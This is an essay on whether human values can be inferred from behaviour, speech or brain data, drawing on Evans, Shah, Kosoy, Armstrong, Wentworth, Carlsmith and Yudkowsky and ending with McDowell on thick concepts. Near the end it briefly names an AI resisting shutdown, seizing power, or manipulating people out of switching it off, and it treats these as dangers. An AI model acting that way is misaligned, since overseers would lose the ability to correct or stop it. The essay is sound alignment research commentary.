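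An invented example shows how this could explain the villager's procrastination. Suppose planting takes 6 units of effort, the trees bring 10 units of benefit a year later, and k is 1. Planting today takes 6 units of effort for a benefit discounted to 10/2 = 5, so the villager puts it off. Planting next year looks better, because the effort is discounted to 6/2 = 3 and the benefit to 10/3, or about 3.3. So the villager sincerely plans to plant next year, but never does. An observer with the right model can still conclude that the villager values the trees more than the effort.

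The observer needs some sign of the plan, since a villager who doesn't want trees also never plants them. In Evans and colleagues' main example, the sign is a route. Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop, and eats there. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to where she started. The model's explanation is that she prefers the café but failed to foresee the temptation. Someone who did foresee it might take a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

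Evans and colleagues then gave their model three episodes in which a person ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, whereas a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

That isn't very strong support. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so the split could have been even, and the share of people who hold a view is a different quantity from a model's confidence in it. The comparison also tests only whether the model's normative assumptions match people's, not whether the model is right about anyone's values. That test is useful if those are the assumptions we want.

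Much of the ambiguity about Alice's route remained even though the observers knew all the restaurants. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the route without telling them what she knew, many said that she hadn't realised the closer donut shop was open, or that she liked the second one better. Knowing which latent variables she values would rule out some explanations, such as a fondness for long walks, but it wouldn't distinguish a false belief from a moment of weakness.

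A bias we understand can even make values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole no matter which of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner. This required assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is strong, since people may be patient about money and impatient about food, and it doesn't rule out the sign flip. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that we already know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

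Shah and colleagues ran experiments with simulated people on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. Some of the simulated people were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation (with or without foreseeing it). Each type also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues used a neural network to model how these people planned, adjusted it to match their behaviour, and inferred the rewards. They then measured how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

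With a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, the inferred rewards were worth 67% of the maximum on average. Training the network to imitate a Boltzmann-rational planner instead raised this to 80%. When the researchers supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks and used them to learn the planner, the rewards inferred for the remaining 1,000 tasks were worth 89.5% of the maximum. When they supplied no rewards, but initialized the network as an optimal planner and then trained the planner and rewards together, the figure was 86.4%. Without that initialization, it was 2.6%.

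The network that started from nothing predicted behaviour better. When the simulated person was optimal, it predicted 72% of their actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started as an optimal planner, and the pattern was similar for other types of simulated person. An observer who judged the two networks by their predictions would have chosen the one whose inferred rewards were almost worthless. This is what we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

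Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by their results, because neural networks are imperfect planners. They also tried using an exact planner and assuming that people act optimally. This recovered at least 96% of the maximum reward for most of the biased people and 87.5% for the short-sighted ones, generally better than the learned planners. But it recovered under 9% for people who were unbiased but noisy, so in these grids, ignoring the noise did far more harm than ignoring the bias. Ignoring bias may do unusually little harm in the grids, because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square has shown the observer where it is, while choices about careers or friends rarely end so clearly.

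The experiments allowed any reward on each of the 196 squares. If the observer had known which seven squares mattered, they would have had to infer only seven numbers and might have needed less data. Shah and colleagues didn't test this. Knowing the squares wouldn't have removed the sign flip, so the observer would still have needed a near-optimal starting point or some known rewards.

### Attributing goals by competence

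Vanessa Kosoy has proposed attributing to an agent the goal that it is unusually good at achieving. In outline, each candidate utility function U gets the score

−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent does) − K(U),

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. The first term rewards explanations on which the agent does something difficult, and the second penalises complicated goals.

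Suppose a random policy produces each of the eight possible villages with equal probability, and the villager produces the one with all three goods. If the villager values all three, only one random policy in eight does as well, so the first term is three bits. If the villager hates all three, every random policy does at least as well, so the first term is zero. It is also zero if the villager wants nothing. If the villager likes doing exactly what they do, the first term is very large, but describing that goal takes about as many bits. The proposal therefore deals with all three strange explanations without a detailed model of human bias.

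The proposal works less well for things that people want but are bad at getting. Suppose the villager values kept promises but is too disorganised to keep them, and ends up with healthy neighbours, a standing forest and broken promises. If the true utility function gives all three variables positive weights, with the smallest on promises, this is the second-best village, and the first term is two bits. Under a utility function that gives kept promises a negative weight, it is the best village, and the first term is three bits. The proposal won't favour the true function unless the false one takes at least one more bit to describe. Observing the villager in more situations would help only if they sometimes managed to keep a promise when it was hard.

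The score also provides little information about trade-offs. If the villager achieves all three goods, the resulting village is best under any positive weights, so all such weights score the same three bits. Knowing the latents makes the candidates shorter to describe and excludes goals such as "do what I did yesterday", but to find the weights we would still need to observe choices where getting more of one good means getting less of another.

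### Looking inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which two opposite sets of values lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one very unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that hand. Alice might call because she wants to win his money and is relying on the odds. Or she might call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence makes her think he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and her decision to call doesn't show which she has.

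Seeing how she reached her decision could show whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. She wants the money if she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above one half, and she wants Bob to win if she estimated it from his behaviour and called because it was below one half. This works only if we know which part of her thinking represents the chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

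Knowing the latents therefore helps this remedy more than any of the others. If we could find the activity in the villager's brain that represents a standing forest, we could check whether the villager's planning is directed at bringing about a standing forest or preventing one. We would still need the normative assumption that people value what their planning is directed at, which addiction makes doubtful.

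Neuroscientists have found activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, that rises with how much people seem to value what they are offered. But they identify signals like this by matching them with choices and ratings. If someone's choices contain a systematic error, a signal that predicts those choices well probably contains it too. There may also be no part of the brain that holds a person's values separately from their planning. *The AI is the model* raises a related doubt about AI systems, because a full utility function for a person might be too large to construct. A planner would then have to keep using its model of the person, and values and planning would no longer be cleanly separate.

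### Asking people

A simpler way to learn what someone thinks is to ask them. The coffee drinker who wants to cut down can say so, and almost anyone can confirm that they want their neighbours to be healthy. This relies on the normative assumption that sincere answers express a person's values, at least when the person has had time to think. That assumption rules out the sign flip and most of the other strange explanations.

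Answers about finer points are less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that what people say they value changes with the order of the questions, that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. So we can't just ask people how rational they are and use their answers as the planner.

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed starting from smaller judgements, which he called partial preferences. People often imagine two situations that differ in only a few respects and think one of them better. They make these judgements using their own concepts, so the judgements give evidence about L as well as g. Armstrong would collect many of them, weight each by how strongly the person holds it, and combine them into a utility function. Where they conflict, he would use the person's views about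 their own preferences, such as a wish to care less about what strangers think.

A person's views won't settle every conflict, so the procedure's designer has to decide the rest. Two reasonable designers could therefore get different weights from the same judgements. Armstrong accepted this and aimed for a good enough result rather than a uniquely correct one.

Knowing the latents makes asking the villager much more practical. The village's states, about a million of them, make roughly 550 billion pairs to compare, but the eight outcomes make only 28. If we also know that each latent is good, other things equal, the answers for 19 of those pairs are obvious, and the villager has to think about only nine. The investigator can then ask each question several times, in different orders and on different days, and see which answers change.

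### Inferring values from other values

Nobody could ask a person about everything they value, and people face many situations they have never thought about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that we can predict most of a person's values from a few basic ones. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if they have never encountered one, because we know they value their health. Similarly, someone will value getting vaccinated if they want to avoid the flu and believe a vaccine will help.

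De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. Each impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of x, according to the person's own beliefs.

Suppose the villager's basic values are health at 5, the forest at 3 and promises at 1. A firebreak would raise the forest's chance of surviving from 90% to 98%, so it is worth 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 to them. Draining a marsh would raise the chance of healthy neighbours from 80% to 90%, so it is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. We can predict that the villager would rather drain the marsh, even if they have never considered either project. Conversely, if the villager is indifferent between two projects, we can infer the ratio between two basic values.

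If we already know which latents the villager values for their own sake, we can work out the value of every project from the three basic values and the villager's beliefs. Most of the remaining questions are about what the villager thinks a project will do, and these may be easier to answer than questions about how much they want it. De Font-Reaulx points out that inverse reinforcement learning often loses this structure. When a person gets vaccinated, it may assign reward to being vaccinated, and then predict that they would want a vaccine that doesn't work.

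The structure alone doesn't separate errors from values. If we reverse the sign of every value, basic and derived, the formula still holds, so we need some other reason to think that health is good. Adding up the impacts also assumes that the basic goods don't interact. And people don't always revise their values when they lose their reasons for holding them. In Demski's ghost example, the formula predicts that people who learn there are no ghosts will give up any duty they valued only for the ghosts' sake, but they may well keep it.

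When derived values depend on false beliefs, it isn't obvious which values a helper should serve. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who smokes because they wrongly think it has almost no effect on their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them do it. If we know that health is one of the latent variables this person values, we know that their mistake matters to them, but not whether they would stop smoking if they learned the truth. That depends on how much they value health compared with the pleasure of smoking.

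## Could the evaluation function itself be a recoverable concept?

People are part of the world, so a system that learns to predict the world has to model them. Its model may well include a latent for what a particular person values, just as it includes one for whether the forest stands. If so, we might be able to find the evaluation function g the same way we find its inputs, by looking for a concept that any good model of the person would contain.

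### Alignment by default

Wentworth made an argument of this kind in his 2020 essay *Alignment by Default*. He uses "natural abstraction" for a concept that many different minds would form if they learned about the same environment, and he tries to make this precise in his later work on natural latents. In the essay, he imagines training an AI system in two stages. The system first learns to predict a large amount of data and forms concepts such as "tree" along the way. If human values are a natural abstraction, it also forms a concept of them. Developers then give it feedback about what people want. The feedback contains mistakes, but the system already has a concept that fits most of it, so it may adopt that concept as its goal instead of learning a more complicated one that reproduces the mistakes.

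Wentworth thought there was about a 10% chance that AI would turn out aligned in this way without any special effort. One difficulty is that mistakes in feedback often follow a pattern. The concept "what the people giving feedback would approve of" is also fairly simple, and it fits the feedback, including the mistakes, better than "what people value" does.

Wentworth was much more optimistic about the first stage, giving it a probability of about 70%. One reader took this to mean a 70% chance that predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. Wentworth replied that the figure was the probability that natural abstractions are real and that the inputs to human values are among them. He had since raised it to at least 85%, but he was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. In 2022 he called himself agnostic on that question and said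 the essay had distinguished the two claims poorly.

His main reason for doubt is that values differ so much between cultures. Concepts of things in the environment seem to carry over more easily. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see it. Trade-offs don't carry over in this way. Two cultures can share a concept of liberty and still disagree about how much of it to give up for safety.

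The 2022 discussion was about *Niceness is unnatural*, in which Nate Soares argues that kindness was only one of many ways evolution could have met the needs it met for our ancestors. Wentworth thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole. But he agreed the human versions might be specific to an environment made up mostly of human minds.

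A weaker claim is that an alien might never invent human values but still form a concept of them to predict humans. One participant in the discussion explained this with shapes. Most civilisations would have a concept of a sphere, while few would think of the shape of a human body until they met humans and needed some shorthand for it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* relies on something like this when it suggests that "what this agent values" looks like a natural abstraction. The weaker claim would be enough for recovering g, but it could fail if there are several equally good ways to say what a person values, or if, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected, concepts that depend on human self-reflection are especially unlikely to be shared.

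### Values as something people learn about

People already seem to have a concept of their own values. Someone may say they thought they wanted a big house but found it disappointing, or that an old ambition was really their parents' idea. These remarks describe beliefs about values, and such beliefs can be wrong and can change with evidence.

Wentworth and Lorell proposed in 2024 that the evidence is felt reward, meaning the brain signals that make things seem pleasant or disgusting. (This differs from a reward function in the earlier sense.) In their example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it, and concludes that it's good. They then learn that it consists of ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower their estimate of how good it is. Later they reflect that they would feel disgust at any insect in their mouth, whatever they valued, so they raise the estimate part of the way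 back.

The last step is ordinary probabilistic reasoning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they really object to eating insects, and that they would certainly feel disgust if they objected. Feeling disgust raises the probability to 91% if people who don't object feel it only 10% of the time, but to just 53% if they feel it 90% of the time, because the automatic reaction would probably have caused the disgust anyway.

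*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) asks what such beliefs are about. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but we can still learn things about him, because the books and films are much easier to predict if we assume they all depict one boy. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that their reward signals are easier to predict if we assume that one consistent valuation generated them. Wentworth and Lorell say that this is an empirical claim and could be false. A year later, *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) still said that we don't know what human values are, "or even whether they're A Thing at all."

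On this account, felt rewards could help identify g, because they come in different strengths and so could be evidence about weights as well as about which things are good. The account also distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Someone may think they value power above almost everything else, then find that they hate the idea of stepping on others to get it. If they would have felt that way all along, they have learned something about their values. Wentworth and Lorell count pregnancy and ageing as changing a person's values, because both alter the reward signals themselves over a long period. They treat a drug rush as faulty data, much as someone watching television would blame the set if half the screen turned blue.

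Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, objected to the drug example. Some users say that a drug hijacks their reward system, but others say it's wonderful and they want more. He thinks the difference depends on whether the idea of themselves taking the drug appeals to them, which may depend on what their friends would think. If he's right, a person partly relies on their existing values to decide which reward signals to trust, so the problem of separating values from errors also arises in the person's own reasoning.

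Another exchange concerned rats, which dislike very salty water until they are short of salt and then find it rewarding. We could say that their values changed, or that they valued a stable internal balance all along. By Wentworth and Lorell's test, the right description is the one that makes the reward signals easier to compress. That test seems reasonable for rats and salt, but it's less clear that it would settle whether someone who grew up among hard-working people values work or just learned to feel good about it.

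### Two batches of behaviour

An AI system that models a person from outside usually sees their behaviour but not their felt reward. We can use the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent to work out what the system could recover. The derivation below is an illustration that doesn't appear in Wentworth and Lorell's paper.

Let X1 and X2 be a villager's decisions about the forest in two separate decades. Assume the villager's policy π stays the same throughout, and the decisions in the first decade don't affect which situations come up in the second. Once we know π, also knowing X1 doesn't help us predict X2. So π mediates between X1 and X2, and by the theorem, any latent that is redundant over them is a function of π.

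The policy itself is roughly redundant if the same situations come up often in both decades, since each batch shows how often the villager plants, fells or does nothing in them. If the forest never caught fire, neither batch shows what the villager would do in a fire, so that part of the policy isn't redundant.

Now consider the reward function R. The villager's behaviour depends on R only through the policy, which is what the planner p produces from it, so π = p(R). It follows that

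H(R | X1) ≥ H(R | π),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. However long a batch is, it can't tell us more about R than the whole policy would. What the policy tells us about R depends on the observer's prior over pairs of planner and reward function. R can be exactly redundant only if the right-hand side is zero, which requires a prior that already ties each possible policy to a single reward function.

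A natural latent must also mediate, which R does only if it accounts for everything the two batches have in common. If some villagers who love forests procrastinate and others don't, the first decade shows which kind this villager is, and that helps predict the second decade even for someone who knows R.

The sign flip, in which a planner and reward function give the same policy as their negatives, shows how large the remaining uncertainty can be. Suppose the observer can work out R from the policy except for its sign. If the prior makes the two pairs equally likely for every policy, they stay equally likely after any amount of behaviour, and one bit of uncertainty never goes away. With odds of 99 to 1 for the ordinary pair, the remaining uncertainty is

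−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

| Prior odds for the ordinary pair over its negative | Uncertainty that no behaviour can remove |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 bit |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 99 to 1 | 0.08 bits |
| 999 to 1 | 0.01 bits |

An error of 0.08 bits is small, only slightly worse than the 0.058 bits for the majority side of Carol's coin, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as approximately redundant. But the observer had the same 99 to 1 odds before seeing the villager do anything. The behaviour may have shown that the villager either loves or hates forests, but only the prior made love more likely than hatred.

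An even split on the sign is different from not knowing whether the villager likes forests. An observer who started at 50% on that question could still find the answer if they were sure that the villager acts on their preferences. The bit of uncertainty that never goes away is about how the villager's preferences turn into actions.

The theorem can't test whether an observer is right, even when the observer's prior is completely confident. Suppose there are only two possible policies, keeping forests and felling them. One observer is certain that villagers do what they want, while another is certain that they always do the opposite. Both assign the same probabilities to everything a villager might do. For each observer, the policy and the reward function determine each other, so the reward function is a natural latent if each batch shows the policy clearly. The theorem then guarantees a dictionary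 between the two latents, but it translates the first observer's "loves forests" as the second observer's "hates forests". Both latents track whether the villager keeps forests, and the observers differ only in how they label this.

An AI system could have a latent that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly, and we could translate it into our own concepts without error, but the translation would still give us no evidence that the person wants what they bring about. Most of us would put the odds that people like the forests they look after well above 99 to 1, so our prior is good enough for that sort of question. It helps much less when a person overworks or keeps putting off seeing their friends, because we aren't sure how much of the behaviour is a mistake.

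### Adding speech

What a person says is also behaviour, so we can include it in the policy and the derivation still holds. But speech may give us a better prior, because we're often more willing to assume that a sincere statement expresses a value than that a habit does.

How much this helps depends on the kind of errors people make. Suppose that, given the rest of a person's behaviour, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, and that people answer a question about it correctly 90% of the time. One answer reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If errors are independent, a second answer that agrees with the first reduces it to about 0.1 bits. But if the 10% of wrong answers come from people who always misreport their values, asking again leaves the uncertainty at 0.47 bits.

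Wentworth suspects that many errors are of the second kind. In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says he suspects that people who name kale salad as their favourite food are choosing the answer that makes them look good. He also points out that people leave out most of what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to make a new material wouldn't think to tell it not to cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process.

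*Human Values ≠ Goodness* gives a more general reason why what people say about their values might mislead. Wentworth suggests that we can detect our values by imagining things and noticing how much we yearn for them. People mostly learn what to call good from parents, teachers, religion and books, and those lessons partly serve other purposes, such as making children easier to manage. If an AI looked for a latent that was redundant over what many people say about values, it might find this shared code of goodness. The code could be a natural concept and still be a poor guide to what any of those people want.

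Several readers thought Wentworth had drawn the line in the wrong place. Byrnes described a 12-year-old girl who loves a style of clothing because older girls wear it. She has absorbed a social norm, but she does yearn for the clothes. Wentworth agreed that this makes the style part of her values, unless she is really feeling anxiety or a wish for people to like her. Another reader firmly endorsed helping sick friends but felt only annoyance, and no yearning, at the thought of delivering their groceries. To decide whether helping is one of this reader's values, we have to choose between what they feel and what they endorse. An AI that recorded both accurately would still need someone to make that choice.

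### Brain recordings and other people

Brain recordings change the derivation more than speech does. Two villagers could behave identically in every situation and still have different brains, so the policy may no longer account for everything a recording shares with behaviour or with another recording. The mediator now has to include something about the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A redundant latent could therefore distinguish a villager who plans to keep the forest from one who plans to fell it but reliably does the opposite.

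The natural-latent conditions wouldn't determine whether a recovered signal represents value or cost. If a signal that rises with the health of the forest satisfies them, so does its negative. To read the signal as value, we would still need the normative assumption that people value what their planning aims at. Also, if Aronowitz is right that values lie partly in how people divide up possibilities, even a complete record of reward and expected value would leave out part of a person's values.

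Recordings would be very useful for testing Wentworth and Lorell's empirical claim, though. We could fit a single valuation to a person's reward signals from one year and see how well it predicts the signals from the next. Accurate predictions would suggest that there is a stable valuation to find, at least for that person.

Observing many people helps in a different way. Suppose 1,000 villagers turn their values into choices with the same planner, and we know everything about that planner except its sign. Suppose also that knowing the sign would let us work out all their reward functions. We then have one bit of uncertainty, rather than the 1,000 we would have if each villager had a separate unknown sign, because flipping the shared planner's sign flips everyone's values at once. If we found out for certain that one villager likes forests, we would know the sign for all of them. But if the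 villagers have different planners, for example because only half of them procrastinate, what we learn from one may mislead us about another.

We could also treat each person as one of the observables, so that X1 is one villager's behaviour and X2 another's. A redundant latent is then something we could work out from either villager alone. It might be that both need food and sleep, or that both belong to a culture that admires honesty. It can't be the exact weight the first villager puts on the forest, unless the second villager's behaviour also reveals it. The more people we include, and the more varied they are, the less a latent redundant over all of them can contain. This fits Wentworth's view that cultural differences count against human values being a natural abstraction. Whatever everyone shares would probably include several inputs to g and the signs of some of them, but few of the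 trade-offs that people argue about.

### Having the concept and acting on it

An AI system may have an incorrect concept of human values, or it may have a correct concept without caring about those values. Evidence that it has a concept, that the concept is correct, or that it cares about the values is easy to mistake for evidence of the other two.

There is fairly good evidence that current AI systems have many human concepts. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that developers first train these systems on a huge amount of human writing, so the systems have to learn early on what people mean by words like "honesty" and "helpfulness". Researchers who look inside the systems often find recognisable human concepts. Carlsmith cautions that this evidence has strong selection effects, presumably because researchers are more likely to notice and report a concept they already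 know.

A system could use such a concept to predict people very well and still be wrong about what they value. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the network that best predicted simulated people's actions inferred nearly worthless rewards. Similarly, an AI's concept of a villager's values might actually be a concept of what the villager usually does, or of what they would say to a stranger. Checking a concept of someone's values is harder than checking a concept of a forest, which we can go and look at, because we first need to settle what counts as evidence about values. The disputes over yearning and endorsement suggest that people haven't settled this.

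A correct concept also doesn't make a system care about what people value. A con artist may understand what a victim values and use that knowledge to rob them. Carlsmith accepts this, but thinks that learning human concepts early makes a system more likely to develop motivations based on them. He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't have made our ancestors care directly about passing on their genes, since they had no concept of genetic fitness. An AI system may already have a concept of honesty when developers start to shape its motivations. This seems to make the right motivations easier to reach, but it doesn't guarantee them.

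Wentworth's plan treats finding the concept and getting the system to act on it as separate steps. In *The Plan*, he hopes to understand AI systems well enough to look through their internal concepts for a good target, and then "retarget the search", making the system's general problem-solving ability pursue that target. *The Plan 2025 Update* keeps both steps. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, describes the second step as finding the parts of an AI that act like a utility function and replacing them with the AI's own concept of the user's values. This assumes that the AI has such parts and that someone can replace them without breaking the rest of the system.

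If the second step worked, mistakes in the concept would matter much more. An AI that uses the wrong weights only to predict a villager's behaviour will make some bad predictions, but if those weights become its goal, it will act on every mistaken trade-off, including in situations the villager has never faced. *The Plan* asks only for "a good alignment target", so Wentworth isn't committed to using the AI's concept of human values. Carlsmith would rather build AI systems that follow instructions safely than ones that pursue a complete account of what people want. He thinks the first kind can tolerate more error in their motivations, because their safety depends mainly on rejecting options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. These motives apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes, and they don't have to match human values exactly as long as together they produce safe behaviour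 in the dangerous situations the system actually meets.

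## Can the relevant variables be picked out without knowing the values?

Searching an AI system's concepts for a good target only helps if we can recognise the right ones. So far we have assumed that we can finish identifying the variables before we start on their weights. That assumption is doubtful if we already need to know something about a person's values to recognise which variables matter to them.

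### Too many natural concepts

In *Take 4* of his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, Charlie Steiner (2022) objects to relying on the hope that human values are a natural abstraction, because there are too many natural abstractions. For example, we could describe a villager's values by what they do, what they say they want, or what they would endorse after thinking for a long time. Each description helps predict something, such as their next purchase, their survey answers, or their later regrets. An AI that models the villager well may have all three concepts, and people disagree about which one should count as the villager's values.

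There are just as many possible inputs to g. A forest has an age, a volume of timber and a population of owls, and any of these could be a natural latent over some set of observations, because the conditions for natural latents are purely statistical. Suppose an AI has 10,000 such concepts and the villager cares about three of them. There are about 167 billion possible sets of three, and nothing in the statistics shows which one is the villager's.

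We could find the list by asking the villager whether they would mind at all if anything in one half of the concepts changed. Each answer halves the search, so 14 questions find one concept and 42 find all three. The answers tell us whether g responds to a variable at all, which is much coarser information than how it trades variables off. So we may be able to collect candidate variables without knowing a person's values, but we can't narrow them to a shortlist without learning something about those values. The procedure is also unrealistic, because nobody can think about 5,000 concepts at once, and people often don't know they would miss something, such as the owls, until it is gone.

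*Reply To*, which its author calls an unconfident response to Steiner, argues that some abstractions are more natural than others, meaning that efficient learning methods favour them more strongly or that they are easier to locate in efficient models of the world. It defines "ideal values" as the part of human values that we would, if fully informed, be happy for a powerful system to pursue. Its author guesses that the most natural concept in this area is a minimal version of ideal values. A comment explains this minimal version as whatever the various models of human values have in common.

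One commenter objected that this seems to concede Steiner's point, because the concept a system would learn would then differ from the values we want it to pursue. Another question in the comments was what anyone could do with the minimal model, and one answer was that a powerful system could pursue it without causing an existential catastrophe.

The more the models share, the more useful the common part would be. Suppose three models of the villager give health, the forest and promises weights of 5, 3 and 1, of 4, 3 and 2, and of 6, 2 and 1. They rank 27 of the 28 pairs of outcomes the same way. They differ on health alone against the forest with kept promises, so the common part gives no guidance there. If the models shared only the signs of the weights, the common part would settle 19 pairs. Models based on what the villager does and on what they endorse might not even share the signs.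 The approach is also somewhat circular, because "ideal values" means values we would be happy with, so we would need to know quite a lot about them to check that a system had found the right minimal version.

A person's concerns may even affect which candidates we find. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a system that has no concept of blue because its sensors can't detect it, and suggests that for almost any concept, one could build an observer whose senses would keep it from forming that concept. This is consistent with the natural-latent theorems, which assume that both agents model the same observables. But someone has to choose the observables. A logger measures timber and a conservationist counts nests, so they may end up with different latents for the same forest. If we avoid this choice by measuring everything we can, we again have thousands of candidates.

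### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky basically rejects the idea that AI systems will share human concepts, at least where it matters. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view about a 10–20% chance of being right.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was less sweeping. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap with human concepts about actions, and much less with reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internals. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI might have no notion of effort, and might instead classify problems by how well each of seven categories of method works on them. He thinks some AI concept might still map onto the human one. But he considers both human values and corrigibility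 (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) heavily reflective.

One commenter gave "appealing" as an example of a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of non-reflective ones. Another questioned "marriage", because after an annulment a Catholic priest may say that the couple were never married, while other people say they were. Another suggestion was that we can always rewrite a reflective concept as a fact about the speaker. For example, "easy to understand" becomes "easy for this person to understand", which an observer with quite different abilities could still learn to predict.

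That seems right, and the map L can handle it, because the world it takes as input includes the person. But a reflective latent may depend on the person's values. An extreme case is the single latent "how good the village is by the villager's own standards". For a villager with weights of 5, 3 and 1, its possible values are 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and g returns the number it receives. Anyone who identified this variable would already know g. So finding the variables leaves the weights unknown only if we can define those variables without mentioning the person's values.

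Reflective concepts are also hard to check when the person isn't there. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines an AI that models everything, including people, as quantum fields. While a human overseer is present, the AI can predict whether that person will approve of something, because approval is a physical event. Without an overseer, it has to rely on a learned stand-in for approval, which isn't guaranteed to match what the person would have said. Another commenter replied that it should be possible to always have someone present.

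About a year and a half later, Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's comment and agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" internally as people do. But he thought the concept might be natural for any mind that needs to predict humans, in which case an AI could have it as a concept about us. We could still use it for alignment, as long as we didn't expect the AI to care about it or to reason with it as humans do. He also doubted that the first jobs he would give a strong AI, mostly hard science and engineering, would need many reflective concepts.

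Wentworth had also come to suspect that corrigibility itself isn't reflective and that only Yudkowsky's way of describing it is. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine how an AI that knows it is prone to errors would want another AI that it builds to behave. We may be able to describe that behaviour directly. Similarly, the meaning of "the tree my grandmother planted" depends on who is speaking, but the phrase may refer to an oak that anyone can find.

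### Counsel and manipulation

A corrigible AI shouldn't talk people out of wanting to switch it off, so a definition of corrigibility has to separate manipulation from honest advice. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people are more likely to call an interaction honest advice if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. They also rely on an intuition about free will. They see an action as manipulated when they trace it back to someone else's will and stop there, as if that will had no causes of its own. According to the essay, this picture is scientifically wrong.

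It then looks for a better definition but finds problems with every candidate. We could penalise an AI for any difference between what a person wants and what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. But true information also changes what people want. A villager who learns that the forest protects the houses from floods may stop wanting to fell it. We could instead require the AI to be indifferent to what people end up wanting. The essay objects that an AI can't explain something difficult without caring whether people end up understanding it, and that what they understand affects what they want.

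Wentworth thinks corrigibility may resemble how we pursue a subgoal without interfering with the larger plan. The essay treats this as a way of limiting an AI's impact, and objects that good advice and manipulation can both have a large impact on a person's goals.

Another option is to count influence as counsel if it moves people towards conclusions they would reach on their own, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. The essay describes this as worth considering but offers no method for training an AI to do it. This definition also relies on the person's own judgement. If a villager wants not to be manipulated, we can't define that variable without already knowing how the villager evaluates things.

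### McDowell's outsider

Philosophers have debated a similar mixture for decades under the name of thick concepts. Eklund (2011) quotes Allan Gibbard's informal definition, which says that people who use a thick term praise or condemn an action for some particular feature it has. "Cruel" and "brave" are standard examples. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they convey little about what an action is like.

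Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs about moral facts. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, they claim that a thick concept splits into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, and that one can master the descriptive part on its own. If so, we can safely look for variables first. The descriptive part of "cruel" would supply a variable for L, and the condemnation would be a negative weight in g.

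John McDowell attacked this claim in his 1981 essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, though he didn't use the term "thick concept". His argument, often called the disentangling argument, goes roughly as follows:

1. If "cruel" were a description plus a condemnation, an outsider could learn the description without any idea why people condemn cruelty.
2. The outsider could then predict how people would apply the word to new cases.
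3. It is doubtful that an outsider could do this, because the cases may have nothing in common apart from how they matter to people with the relevant concerns.
4. So we shouldn't assume that there is a separate descriptive part.

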